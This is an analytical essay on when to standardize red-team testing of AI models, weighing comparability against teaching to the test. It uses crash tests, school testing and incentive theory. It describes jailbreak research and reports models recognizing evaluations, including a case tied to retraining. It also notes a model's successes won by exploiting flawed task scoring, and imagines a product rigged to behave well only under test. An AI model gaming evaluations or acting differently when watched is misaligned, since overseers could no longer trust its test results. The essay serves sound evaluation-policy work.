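# When to standardize the adversarial testing of AI models

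## What adversarial testing is and which parts of it can be standardized

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, means attacking an AI model to find out how it fails. Testers try to make the model do things that its developer or the law forbids, such as revealing private data or helping with a crime, and report what worked so that the developer can fix the model. The term "red teaming" comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in cooperation with the developer. The practice is now routine at large developers. Microsoft's team, founded in 2018, had examined more than 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*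 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Anyone planning such a test has to choose between searching freely and following a fixed procedure. A free search finds faults nobody expected. When the Microsoft team tested a model that reads both text and images, the model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on top of a picture. A fixed list of typed attacks would have missed this. But a fixed procedure gives results that a buyer or regulator can compare. Finding the picture attack in one model doesn't show whether a rival's model is safer. The EU's AI Act already calls for "standardised protocols" in evaluating the most capable general-purpose models. However, a developer who knows the protocol can fix the faults it measures and leave the others.

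### The parts of a test

Suppose an online bookshop runs a chatbot that discusses novels but isn't allowed to reveal their endings. A tester who wants to attack it must make several decisions.

The threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Here the attacker is an impatient customer who can only type into the chat window and has one evening. If the attacker were an employee who could rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, the threat model would be different and the test would be much harder to pass.

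The attack goals are the specific things the tester tries to obtain, such as the endings of 100 named novels. The attacks are the inputs the tester uses to get them, such as a plain question, a plea from a "teacher" preparing a lesson, or a request for the first page of a sequel. An input that gets the chatbot to comply is a jailbreak. The tester can use a fixed attack set, chosen in full beforehand, or adaptive attacks, each revised based on the chatbot's last reply.

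Another part of the test is the effort allowed, meaning the number of tries, the hours and the tools. If every try has an independent 2% chance of extracting a novel's ending, testers with one try per novel will extract about 2 endings out of 100, while testers with fifty tries per novel will extract about 64 from the same chatbot.

A judge, either a person or a program, must also decide whether each reply counts as a leak. A program that searches replies for the murderer's name would wrongly flag a list of characters and miss "the narrator did it". Even an exact rule can be useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge that declares an attack successful whenever the reply contains the word "hibiscus".

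The score is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. If the judge counts 64 of 100 goals as achieved, the rate is 64%.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier red-teaming exercises and found no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. The exercises differed in their threat models (where the testers had specified one), what they attacked, the people and resources they used, and what people did with the findings.

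### Searching and measuring

In exploratory testing, the testers are looking for unknown faults, so they choose and change their attacks freely. A single example, such as a transcript in which the chatbot gives away an ending, is enough to show that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this use of red teaming to an "existence proof", and they stress that much red teaming neither can nor should produce a measurement.

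A measurement has to support a claim about more than the attacks the testers happened to try. If one shop's chatbot scores 64% and another's 40%, a buyer wants to conclude that the first leaks more often with customers in general. That follows only if both tests assumed the same kind of customer and allowed the same effort, and the judge made the same kinds of mistakes on both chatbots.

The Microsoft team's experience suggests that exploration will still be needed as measurement methods improve. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, cover harms that somebody has already described. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount how the team built an automated scammer that could hold a conversation with its victim by connecting a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. A benchmark that scores single written replies does not test for that kind of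 harm.

When testers find nothing, exploration supports weaker conclusions than measurement should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a lack of findings does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources. It also lists several things that can change the outcome: who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run, and which tools the model can use.

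After testers discover a possible fault, they can design a way to measure it. In another Microsoft operation, the testers suspected that an image generator would fall back on stereotypes about men and women. They wrote prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without stating their sex, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand to count how often the stereotypes appeared. Nobody can write a procedure for a fault that nobody has thought of, so a protocol will always lag behind exploration to some extent. Deciding to standardize partly means deciding how much lag is tolerable.

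### Five layers that can be standardized separately

People who call for standard red teaming may want different things. Some want agreed definitions, while others want a public list of attacks and a legal threshold. It helps to separate five layers because they differ in how much room they leave for teaching to the test, which means improving the score without equally improving what the test should measure.

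| Layer | What the bookshop test would fix | What becomes comparable | Room for teaching to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as an ending, an attack, a leak | Descriptions of tests and faults | Almost none |
| Process and tester competence | Who tests, with what skills, in which steps | The care behind a test | Little |
| Reporting | What the tester must write down | The evidence behind a score | Little |
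| Measuring instrument | The novels, the attacks, the tries, the judge | The scores | Much, if the attacks are fixed and public |
| Pass mark | At most 5 endings in 100 | The verdicts | Most, since developers now have a target |

Standardization has progressed furthest on vocabulary. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, complains that "different organizations evaluate different implicit attack sets", so that two firms can both claim to have tested for jailbreaks while having hardly any attacks in common. In response, it classified single-message jailbreaks by how they work, with every attack in exactly one category. It expressly said that the classification was not a benchmark. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST that is open for comment until 18 December 2026, offers a broader taxonomy and glossary.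 Neither document produces a score that a developer could inflate. There is still a milder risk that testers who work through a classification branch by branch will stop looking for attacks it leaves out.

AI testers can borrow a good deal of their process from computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a preparation stage before the attack or a stage for analysing vulnerabilities. Security testers, by contrast, have rules of engagement, structured threat modelling and agreed ways of disclosing what they find. Standards bodies have begun to address this. ISO and IEC, the two main international ones, registered a joint project on red teaming in April 2025. Its scope covers terms, planning, execution and reporting, but not a fixed attack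 set or a pass mark. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, has published a step-by-step best-practice document for outside evaluators.

A common process makes it easier to tell a careful test from a careless one, though two careful teams may still find different faults. A developer can also go through every step for show, using a lenient tester and a narrow brief. Feffer and colleagues warned of this kind of problem when they wrote that red teaming, offered as the answer to every regulatory concern, "verges on security theater".

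Shared reporting rules are less demanding than a shared test, but they are still surprisingly useful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what claim the test should support, which system they tested and with which safeguards, how much effort they allowed, how they drew out the behaviour, and how they checked that the result was valid. Two of its examples show why a score needs these details. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, let models attack simulated computer networks and raised the limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from 10 million to 100 million. Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. METR, an independent evaluation group, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about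 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

Both examples concern models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, but effort and faulty scoring distort adversarial tests in the same way. Reporting these details lets readers see when two tests differ, though it doesn't make those tests comparable. OpenAI, whose own models are among those tested, makes its list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and a developer could use that exception to withhold a lot.

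The measuring instrument is the layer most people picture when they hear "standard test". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes one that FAR.AI, a research organization, built in July 2026. FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-designed ones against four leading models of the time. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one field of serious misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert-designed ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

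The instrument clearly separated the models, but the yield depended heavily on who combined the building blocks. For Grok, experts raised it from about 6% to 77% using the same blocks. The two vulnerable models were still weak in much the same fields under both methods. I would trust an instrument like this more for ranking models than for measuring how safe any of them is.

 The testers also left adaptive attacks out of this version, so a count of zero says little about an attacker who keeps adjusting.

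*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, describes another design, which runs an ordinary safety test, then a standard set of jailbreaks, and reports the difference between the two results. Another option is to leave the attacks free and measure the effort they take. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, in a talk summarized as *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the testers eventually broke every model. Measuring time leaves testers much of their freedom to explore and still produces a number, but the number means little unless the testers are about equally skilled, so this option depends on the process layer. A fixed public list doesn't depend on the testers' skill, but a developer can train directly against it. Keeping the items secret or replacing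 them often reduces that problem.

Timm and colleagues set a deliberately low pass mark, which requires a model to resist readily available jailbreaks for which other developers already use known defences. They say passing does not guarantee that a model is secure, but failing shows that the developer has neglected available protections. MLCommons instead grades systems against a reference system, so a grade depends on how good the reference is. In its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". Any pass mark changes what a developer gains from a repair. If the bookshop's limit is 5 endings and its chatbot leaks 6, the easiest way to pass is to block one novel.

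Setting a pass mark requires a standard test, and a standard test requires at least some shared vocabulary, but regulators can take the earlier steps without taking the later ones. They could standardize the terms and reporting rules now and leave the attacks unstandardized for years.

### Passing without deserving to

A product can pass a test that it ought to fail in three ways, and each calls for a different countermeasure.

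Narrow improvement is a real change in the product, but only on the items the test covers. For example, the bookshop stops its chatbot from spoiling the 100 novels on the list, but the chatbot still spoils all the others. Timm and colleagues expected something similar from AI developers, so they rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them, reasoning that providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. Testers can expose narrow improvement by using new test items.

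They do nothing to stop the shop from submitting a special specimen, an item prepared for the test that differs from the product sold. The shop might give the tester a chatbot with a second program checking every reply, then leave that program out of the public version because it slows the conversation. To prevent this, the tester has to obtain the product as customers get it, and the report has to identify the version tested and its safeguards.

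Test recognition is harder to rule out, because the tested model can be identical to the one on sale. A hundred requests for endings from one account in an hour do not look like ordinary shopping, and a chatbot that becomes more guarded under such conditions will behave better in the test than with customers. Recognition distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI cites a test by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might lead to its retraining or block its release. Apollo found that the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting a test in 52% of samples and in none of the comparison samples, but the model still answered correctly. Testers can try to make their tests look more like normal use, but they also need to compare behaviour inside and outside the test, because inspecting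 the product would not reveal a difference.

Crash tests and materials tests are fair comparisons for standardized adversarial testing, because they too replace varied real-world conditions with a laboratory procedure that manufacturers know in advance. But a concrete barrier stays the same from test to test, while Davies describes attackers and defenders of AI models adapting to each other. AI models also change within months, faster than evaluation methods have improved, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from the Georgetown research centre CSET.

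## What theory says about fixed tests and those who must pass them

Economists and social scientists studied teaching to the test long before adversarial testing of chatbots began. Their models identify what matters, above all the cost of repairs and how much the developer knows about the test in advance. The models can't predict how far a particular AI developer would distort a particular protocol.

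### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities changed how they managed money, an experience that *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls "troublesome and at times unhappy". Past figures had suggested a steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, so officials expected to control the money supply through interest rates. Once they tried, banks changed their behaviour and the relationship broke down.

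Goodhart's law began as an informal remark rather than a theorem. *goodharts law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased it in its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her version is stronger than the original, which describes only a tendency.

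Suppose that among twenty bookshop chatbots, the ones that leak fewer of 100 listed endings also leak fewer endings in general. A buyer could then learn a lot from the list, partly because no shop is trying to do well on it. If the shops found out that the list decided sales and patched their chatbots for the listed novels, the buyer could no longer learn as much from it.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a test score can become misleading, some of which involve no gaming. For example, a developer who tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has probably picked one that got somewhat lucky, so customers will see worse results than the score suggested. Retesting the chosen version with new attacks would correct for the luck.

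The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying public programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In the US city of Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Soviet factories made the largest nails they could when planners set targets by weight, and the smallest when planners counted items. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

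Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less informative when people use it as a target. Campbell's law also covers damage to the work being measured. The bookshop could get a perfect score by making its chatbot refuse to discuss novels at all. The score would be accurate, since the chatbot would leak nothing, but customers would have a worse chatbot.

### Work that the test does not measure

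Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalized the problem in 1991. In their model, a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, rewards an agent who has several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task. A bigger reward for a measured task leads the agent to put more effort into it and, if the tasks compete for the same time, less into the others.

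With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

reward = (B1 − k × B2) / (1 + N)

B1 is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and B2 is the value of a little more unmeasured work. k is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. N is zero or more, and it grows with the noise in the measurement and the agent's dislike of risk.

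Suppose both kinds of work are worth 10 and there is no noise. If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the best reward is 10. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward falls to 5, and at one-for-one displacement it falls to zero. If the tasks instead help each other, so that each extra unit of measured work adds half a unit of unmeasured work, k is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 15, more than the measured work is worth by itself. A regulator therefore needs to know whether fixing tested faults displaces other safety work or makes it easier.

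Displacement is especially harmful when an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose a developer splits 100 days of safety work evenly between tested and untested faults. After the regulator announces a reward for the test score, the developer spends 90 days on tested faults and 10 on untested ones. If harm came at random from both kinds of fault, the total protection might be about the same as before. But an attacker who can find the untested faults now faces only 10 days of safety work instead of 50. In a milder case, some carmakers reinforced only the driver's side of their cars because a new crash test struck that side.

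Holmström and Milgrom showed that a principal may sometimes do better with flat pay, even when the measured task is easy to score, if the unmeasured task is essential and the agent will do a reasonable amount of work anyway. They gave the example of teachers, who might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores. They also proposed giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. An AI developer could do this by keeping its exploratory testers separate from the staff who prepare for the official test, and by not judging the testers on that test's result.

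The argument for flat pay depends on the agent doing unmeasured work without a reward. Some developers will do so because they care about safety or fear lawsuits. But a test can't displace safety work at a developer that would otherwise do none.

### Secret and announced tests

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked how much people should know about a test beforehand. The model starts with police who can watch only a few roads. If drivers don't know which ones, they risk a fine everywhere, and if the fine is high enough, they slow down everywhere. If the risk is too small to matter, they speed everywhere, and the police do better to announce where they will be so that drivers at least slow down on those roads.

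The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model has 100 faults. A regulator tests 10 of them and fines the developer 100 for each of those it hasn't fixed. One developer can fix a fault for 5, while another has to spend 20, perhaps because it has fewer skilled staff or its safeguards annoy paying customers.

If the regulator chooses the 10 faults at random and keeps them secret, each unfixed fault has a one-in-ten chance of costing 100, or 10 on average. Fixing a fault is then worthwhile if the fix costs 5 but not if it costs 20. If the regulator announces the 10 faults, each of them is certain to cost 100 if left unfixed, and the other 90 cost nothing.

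| | Fixing a fault costs 5 | Fixing a fault costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test | Fixes all 100, for 500 | Fixes none, and expects 1,000 in fines |
| Announced test | Fixes 10, for 50 | Fixes 10, for 200 |

With secrecy, the capable developer fixes 90 more faults and the reluctant one fixes 10 fewer. "Reluctant" refers only to the cost of repairs, so a well-meaning start-up could count as reluctant and a cynical giant as capable.

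A regulator facing both kinds of developer has to consider how common each is. If three in ten developers are capable, a secret test gets an average of 30 faults fixed per developer, compared with 10 for an announced one. With these numbers, the secret test gets more faults fixed on average whenever more than a tenth of developers are capable. But it leaves the other seven models with all their original faults, and a criminal who can choose among the ten will use one of those. A regulator mainly worried about such a criminal might prefer the announced test despite its lower average.

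Secrecy would also get the reluctant developer to fix its faults if the fine rose above 200, or if the regulator tested more than 20 of the 100 faults. If the regulator can do neither, it can announce part of the test. Suppose it publishes a list of 40 faults and says that it will secretly draw its 10 from that list. Each listed fault now has a one-in-four chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs 25 on average, and both developers fix all 40. With the same amount of testing, the regulator gets four times as many repairs as it would by announcing the exact 10, though the capable developer fixes 60 fewer faults than under full secrecy.

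*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) presents a model in which occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimize crime. Spreading the same effort evenly may deter almost nobody.

These results rest on several assumptions that adversarial testing often violates. The developer in the example knows all 100 faults and only has to decide which to fix. Real developers must also find the faults, which costs money. That expense puts more developers in the reluctant group under a secret test, whereas an announced test reveals some of the faults without a search.

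The test must also stay secret. If a regulator reuses its 10 items and they leak after the first year, it will unintentionally be running an announced test in the second. Developers of AI benchmarks have tried to prevent this with held-out tests, whose items they keep from the people being tested.

The example also treats all faults as equally serious. If the 10 announced faults cause 60% of the harm, the announced test removes 60% of the harm from every model, and a secret test does better on average only if more than 60% of developers are capable. This reasoning favours announcing a test when experts agree on a few very serious faults, but it is less helpful for faults that nobody has ranked yet.

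Finally, the developer in this example can only make repairs or pay fines. Suppose it could also cheat, by spending 300 once to make its product recognize the test and behave well only during it. Under the secret test, that costs less than 100 repairs at any price in the table, and less than the expected fines. Under the announced test, 10 repairs cost at most 200, so cheating isn't worthwhile. A demanding secret test can therefore make cheating more attractive, so a regulator that uses one also has to check how the product behaves outside the test.

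### Pupils who took a familiar and an unfamiliar test

Schools are a good place to check for teaching to the test, because researchers can give the same pupils two tests in the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. It published each school's scores, and staff felt pressure to raise them. In 1990 the researchers gave third-grade pupils the old Test C and compared the results with the district's Test B scores.

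About 750 pupils in 34 schools took both the familiar test and the unfamiliar one. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the familiar test and the 51st on the unfamiliar one, a difference of about seven months of schooling. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 48th percentile on the familiar test and the 35th on the unfamiliar one. The difference in reading was small, 42nd against 38th, and disappeared when the researchers expressed the scores as grade levels.

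The mathematics scores fit the same explanation. When the district introduced Test B, the median school's result fell by about half a school year, then recovered as teachers got used to the test. The improvement did not carry over to Test C, the old test, where the result was about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986, when teachers were still preparing pupils for it.

Low motivation seems unlikely to explain the gap on Test C. To check whether pupils tried less hard on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave a smaller group a parallel form of Test B, which had different questions built to the same plan. Like Test C, this form didn't count, but the median mathematics percentile was 78 on both versions of Test B. Practice from having just taken Test B could still have hidden a small effect of low motivation.

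Pupils did equally well on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same design, so they hadn't just memorized the questions. They seem to have learned things specific to that kind of test. A regulator that replaced only the questions would have found no inflation. In another comparison, the researchers wrote a mathematics test that covered similar content to Test B but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with several right answers. Even after they adjusted for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts, scores were 15 percentile points below those on Test B. Testers who want to expose narrow improvement in AI models may therefore need new kinds of attack as well as new examples of the old kinds.

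The study covers one district and one grade, and the researchers called their findings preliminary. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that neither the district nor the tests are identified, which makes the study hard to check. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts saw taking part as politically risky. The study also had no matching district without pressure on scores, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the stakes rather than ordinary familiarity with a test. Whatever the cause, a parent who looked only at Test B would have overestimated how much mathematics the pupils knew.

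The familiar test still had some value. Pupils at the 51st percentile on an unfamiliar test had learned about as much mathematics as the average American pupil, and the reading scores were barely misleading. Distortion varied between subjects within the same schools, so there is little reason to expect the same amount of distortion for every kind of AI fault.

### Fixing a standard too early or too late

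A regulator that accepts some distortion still has to decide when to fix a protocol. In 1987, the economic historian Paul David described this problem for rival technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Early on, a small push from government can decide which one wins. Later, even a large push may fail because users have bought equipment and learned to use it. David called the early period a "narrow window". Officials know least about the technologies during that period, so he compared them to "blind giants". If they choose badly, everyone is stuck with an inferior standard, and people who invested in the losing technology become "angry orphans". He suggested that governments could sometimes do more good by keeping the choice open until they had learned more.

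David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, drew the problem of when to set a standard as two humps on a graph, which became known as the two elephants. The first hump is a burst of research after a discovery, and the second is the investment that follows when companies start to build products. Clark argued that standards belong in the gap between them. If a committee writes the standard during the research, it will standardize ideas that people don't yet understand well. If it waits until the investment, companies will have committed to different designs and will ignore the standard or fight it. When the two humps are too close together, the committee doesn't have enough time between them to write a standard.

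Standardizing adversarial tests too early leads developers to spend money on passing a poor test while buyers trust the results. Waiting too long leaves buyers unable to compare models in the meantime, and each developer gets attached to a private test on which its own product does well.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a protocol adopted today has a 40% chance of measuring the wrong thing, and that two more years of research would reduce that to 10%. A wrong protocol does 10 units of harm, and every year without a protocol does 1. The expected harm of acting today is 4 units. The expected harm of waiting is 3 units, 2 from the delay and 1 from the remaining risk, so waiting is better. If every year without a protocol did 2 units of harm, the expected harm of waiting would be 5, and the regulator should act today.

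How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. If the regulator could replace a wrong protocol quickly, so that it did only 3 units of harm, acting today would do 1.2 units of harm on average, and waiting would do 2.3 even at the lower figure for harm from delay. Tests are easier to replace than plugs or railway gauges, because a laboratory can run an old and a new version side by side for a year. A glossary or a reporting rule is even easier to revise. A pass mark written into law is much harder to change, because firms will have designed products around it and some will lobby to keep it.

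David and Clark also assume that people learn something lasting by waiting, which is doubtful for AI. Companies are already investing heavily while researchers still disagree about how to measure a jailbreak, so Clark's gap may never open. And if each new generation of models makes much of the previous research obsolete, two more years might leave the chance of a wrong protocol at 40%, and the regulator would have accepted the drawbacks of delay for no benefit.

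### Finite safeguards and the NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof and concluded from it that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, had published the proof a month earlier in a security journal paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

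Vassilev (2025), an earlier version of the article, gives the steps of the proof. It treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.

The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than one billion bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are one billion bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The same argument works for any other large number.

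Suppose the checker could verify, for even one forbidden prompt, that no program shorter than a billion bits can print it. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order, stops at the first prompt for which the checker accepts this statement, and prints that prompt. The program would be much shorter than a billion bits, because the number one billion takes only 30 bits to write down and the rest of the program stays the same length whatever number one picks. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

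Vassilev's proof shows that every finite checker misses some truths about forbidden prompts. But the truth it misses concerns the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without that information. Vassilev also concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That conclusion needs a further step, since a guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and lets nothing through. Guardrails are hard to build because the system must also answer legitimate questions, and the proof doesn't include that requirement.

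There are more practical reasons to expect that a useful system will have holes. Vassilev points out that people can express the same intention in endlessly many ways, and that filters handle ambiguous language poorly. Real systems limit prompt length, so in principle somebody could list every forbidden prompt, but the list would be far too long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are too many to test.

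The proof is about guardrails and doesn't directly apply to sets of test items. A perfect score on a finite test still can't show that a model has no jailbreaks, for reasons of ordinary statistics that don't depend on Gödel. If testers draw 300 attacks at random from some large collection and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the attacks in the collection would succeed. That is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 1,000 random attacks from the collection is almost certain to get through. Attackers also try attacks from outside the collection, which the 1% bound doesn't cover.

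The proof also doesn't establish how many successful attacks exist or how much effort it takes to find them, and it doesn't show how to construct one. Vassilev expects that adding rules against newly discovered attacks will make attackers' work harder. NIST's announcement recommends that developers keep red teams searching, update guardrails as they find new attacks, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. On that view, a certificate from a single test soon goes out of date, but regular tests with a changing protocol would still be useful, especially if they also measured the attacker's effort.

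### What only data can settle

The most important unknown is how many untested faults each repair also fixes. In the example with 100 faults, an announced test got only 10 fixed because each repair fixed one fault. If each repair also fixed five untested faults, both capable and reluctant developers would fix 60 under the announced test. A secret test would then do better on average only if more than 60% of developers were capable, instead of more than 10%. The advice to a regulator could reverse depending on this one number, which can't be derived from theory. The same is true of the sign of Holmström and Milgrom's k, which has a similar role.

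Regulators would also need to know what repairs cost different developers, how soon secret test items leak, and whether measurement methods are improving faster than the models are changing. Some of this requires experiments on AI models. The broader question of whether better scores on a published test go with less harm in actual use requires field data. Car safety can provide such data, because carmakers have designed cars to meet published crash tests for decades and road deaths are counted independently of those tests.

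## What standard crash tests did for car safety

Since 1979, governments, insurers and motoring groups have crashed new cars under fixed conditions and published the results by make and model. Carmakers know the conditions in advance and design for them. Researchers have compared the scores with deaths and injuries on real roads and generally found that people in higher-scoring cars were more likely to survive a crash. It is harder to tell how much of that difference is due to the tests.

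### How the tests became standard

In 1977, after ten years of argument, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued an airbag rule that included a 30 mph crash test. Joan Claybrook, who then ran the agency, thought requiring a higher speed was politically unfeasible. She told the story in a 2019 speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety programme. NHTSA's engineers suggested crashing cars at 35 mph and publishing each model's results. The president of General Motors then admitted that his company tested its cars at 31 mph, whereas Claybrook had assumed that carmakers tested at 4 or 5 mph above the required speed to be safe.

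The new tests had no budget, so NHTSA paid for them with money meant for enforcing the safety standards. Small Japanese cars, which were selling well because they used little fuel, did badly. Claybrook warned their makers before publication, and the makers had statements ready about how they were improving their cars when NHTSA released the results in 1979. A free booklet of results drew 450,000 requests after Claybrook offered it on a television talk show.

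The programme became the New Car Assessment Program, or NCAP. It had no pass mark, so a car that did badly could still go on sale. That made it easier for NHTSA to choose a severe test, a crash at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy than one at 30 mph.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, started its own ratings in 1995 with a frontal test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. It added a side test in 2003. Euro NCAP, a programme founded in 1996, combined a frontal and a side test into a star rating.

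### What had to exist first

Designing a useful crash test requires knowing which crashes kill people. NHTSA has records of fatal crashes on US public roads going back to 1975. Hitting a wall at 35 mph changes a car's speed about as much as the average fatal frontal crash does, according to Kahane's *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994). IIHS also relied on crash records for its side test. SUVs and pickups are deadlier than cars when they hit another vehicle's side, so IIHS gave its moving barrier the height and shape of an SUV's front. It chose dummies the size of small women because women are more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side crashes, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011).

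The dummies' readings also had to mean something for human bodies. GAO's *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, gives the formulas behind the star ratings that NHTSA introduced in December 1993:

head risk = 1 / (1 + exp(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

chest risk = 1 / (1 + exp(5.55 − 0.0693 × G))

combined risk = head risk + chest risk − (head risk × chest risk)

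HIC, the head injury criterion, combines how sharply and how long the dummy's head decelerates. G is the chest's deceleration in multiples of gravity, and exp is the exponential function. The subtraction in the last line avoids double-counting people with both injuries.

The legal limits in the 30 mph test were an HIC of 1,000 and a chest deceleration of 60 g. A car with exactly those readings in the 35 mph test had a head risk of 18% and a chest risk of 20%. Its combined risk was 34%, which earned three stars out of five. Halving the HIC and cutting the chest reading to 45 g would lower the combined risk to about 11%, enough for four stars. AI testers have no established formula of this kind for turning an attack success rate into a chance that somebody gets hurt.

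Laboratories also needed a crash they could reproduce. Driving a car into a rigid wall at a set speed is about as simple as a crash can be, and it is equivalent to a head-on collision with a car of the same weight. IIHS specified a 3,300-pound barrier that struck the driver's side at a right angle at 31 mph. Even with a fixed procedure, GAO doubted that moderate differences between scores would reappear in a retest, because NHTSA usually crashed only one car of each model.

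### Test scores and deaths on the road

Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, showed that comparing the death rates of high-scoring and low-scoring models is a misleading way to check a crash test, because different models attract different drivers. Among cars from model years 1985 to 1987, the Corvette had 520 deaths per million registered cars per year, while the Volvo 740/760 had 60. Different drivers are a more plausible explanation for this gap than a nearly ninefold difference in how well the cars protected people in a crash. Adjusting for age, sex and car size doesn't solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially a Toyota Corolla sold under another name, yet after these adjustments the Nova had 95% of the expected deaths and the Corolla 70%.

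Kahane therefore studied head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was speeding. Kahane found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or very similar ones. Kahane then estimated how many drivers would be expected to die, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes, and compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths.

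In 125 of these collisions, one model had recorded more than 56 g at the chest in the test and the other 56 g or less. In the worse-scoring cars, 80 drivers died, compared with an expected 68.2. In the better-scoring cars, 74 died, compared with an expected 77.6. Drivers of the better-scoring cars therefore had a 19% lower risk of death. When Kahane combined the head, chest and leg readings, drivers of cars with good scores had a 20 to 25% lower risk of death.

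However, Kahane found no significant difference between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones. Using a different method, GAO similarly found that the worst-scoring fifth of models had clearly higher death rates, but that the other four fifths did not differ significantly from one another. Scores like these can help a regulator find the worst products, but they are less helpful to a buyer choosing between two decent ones.

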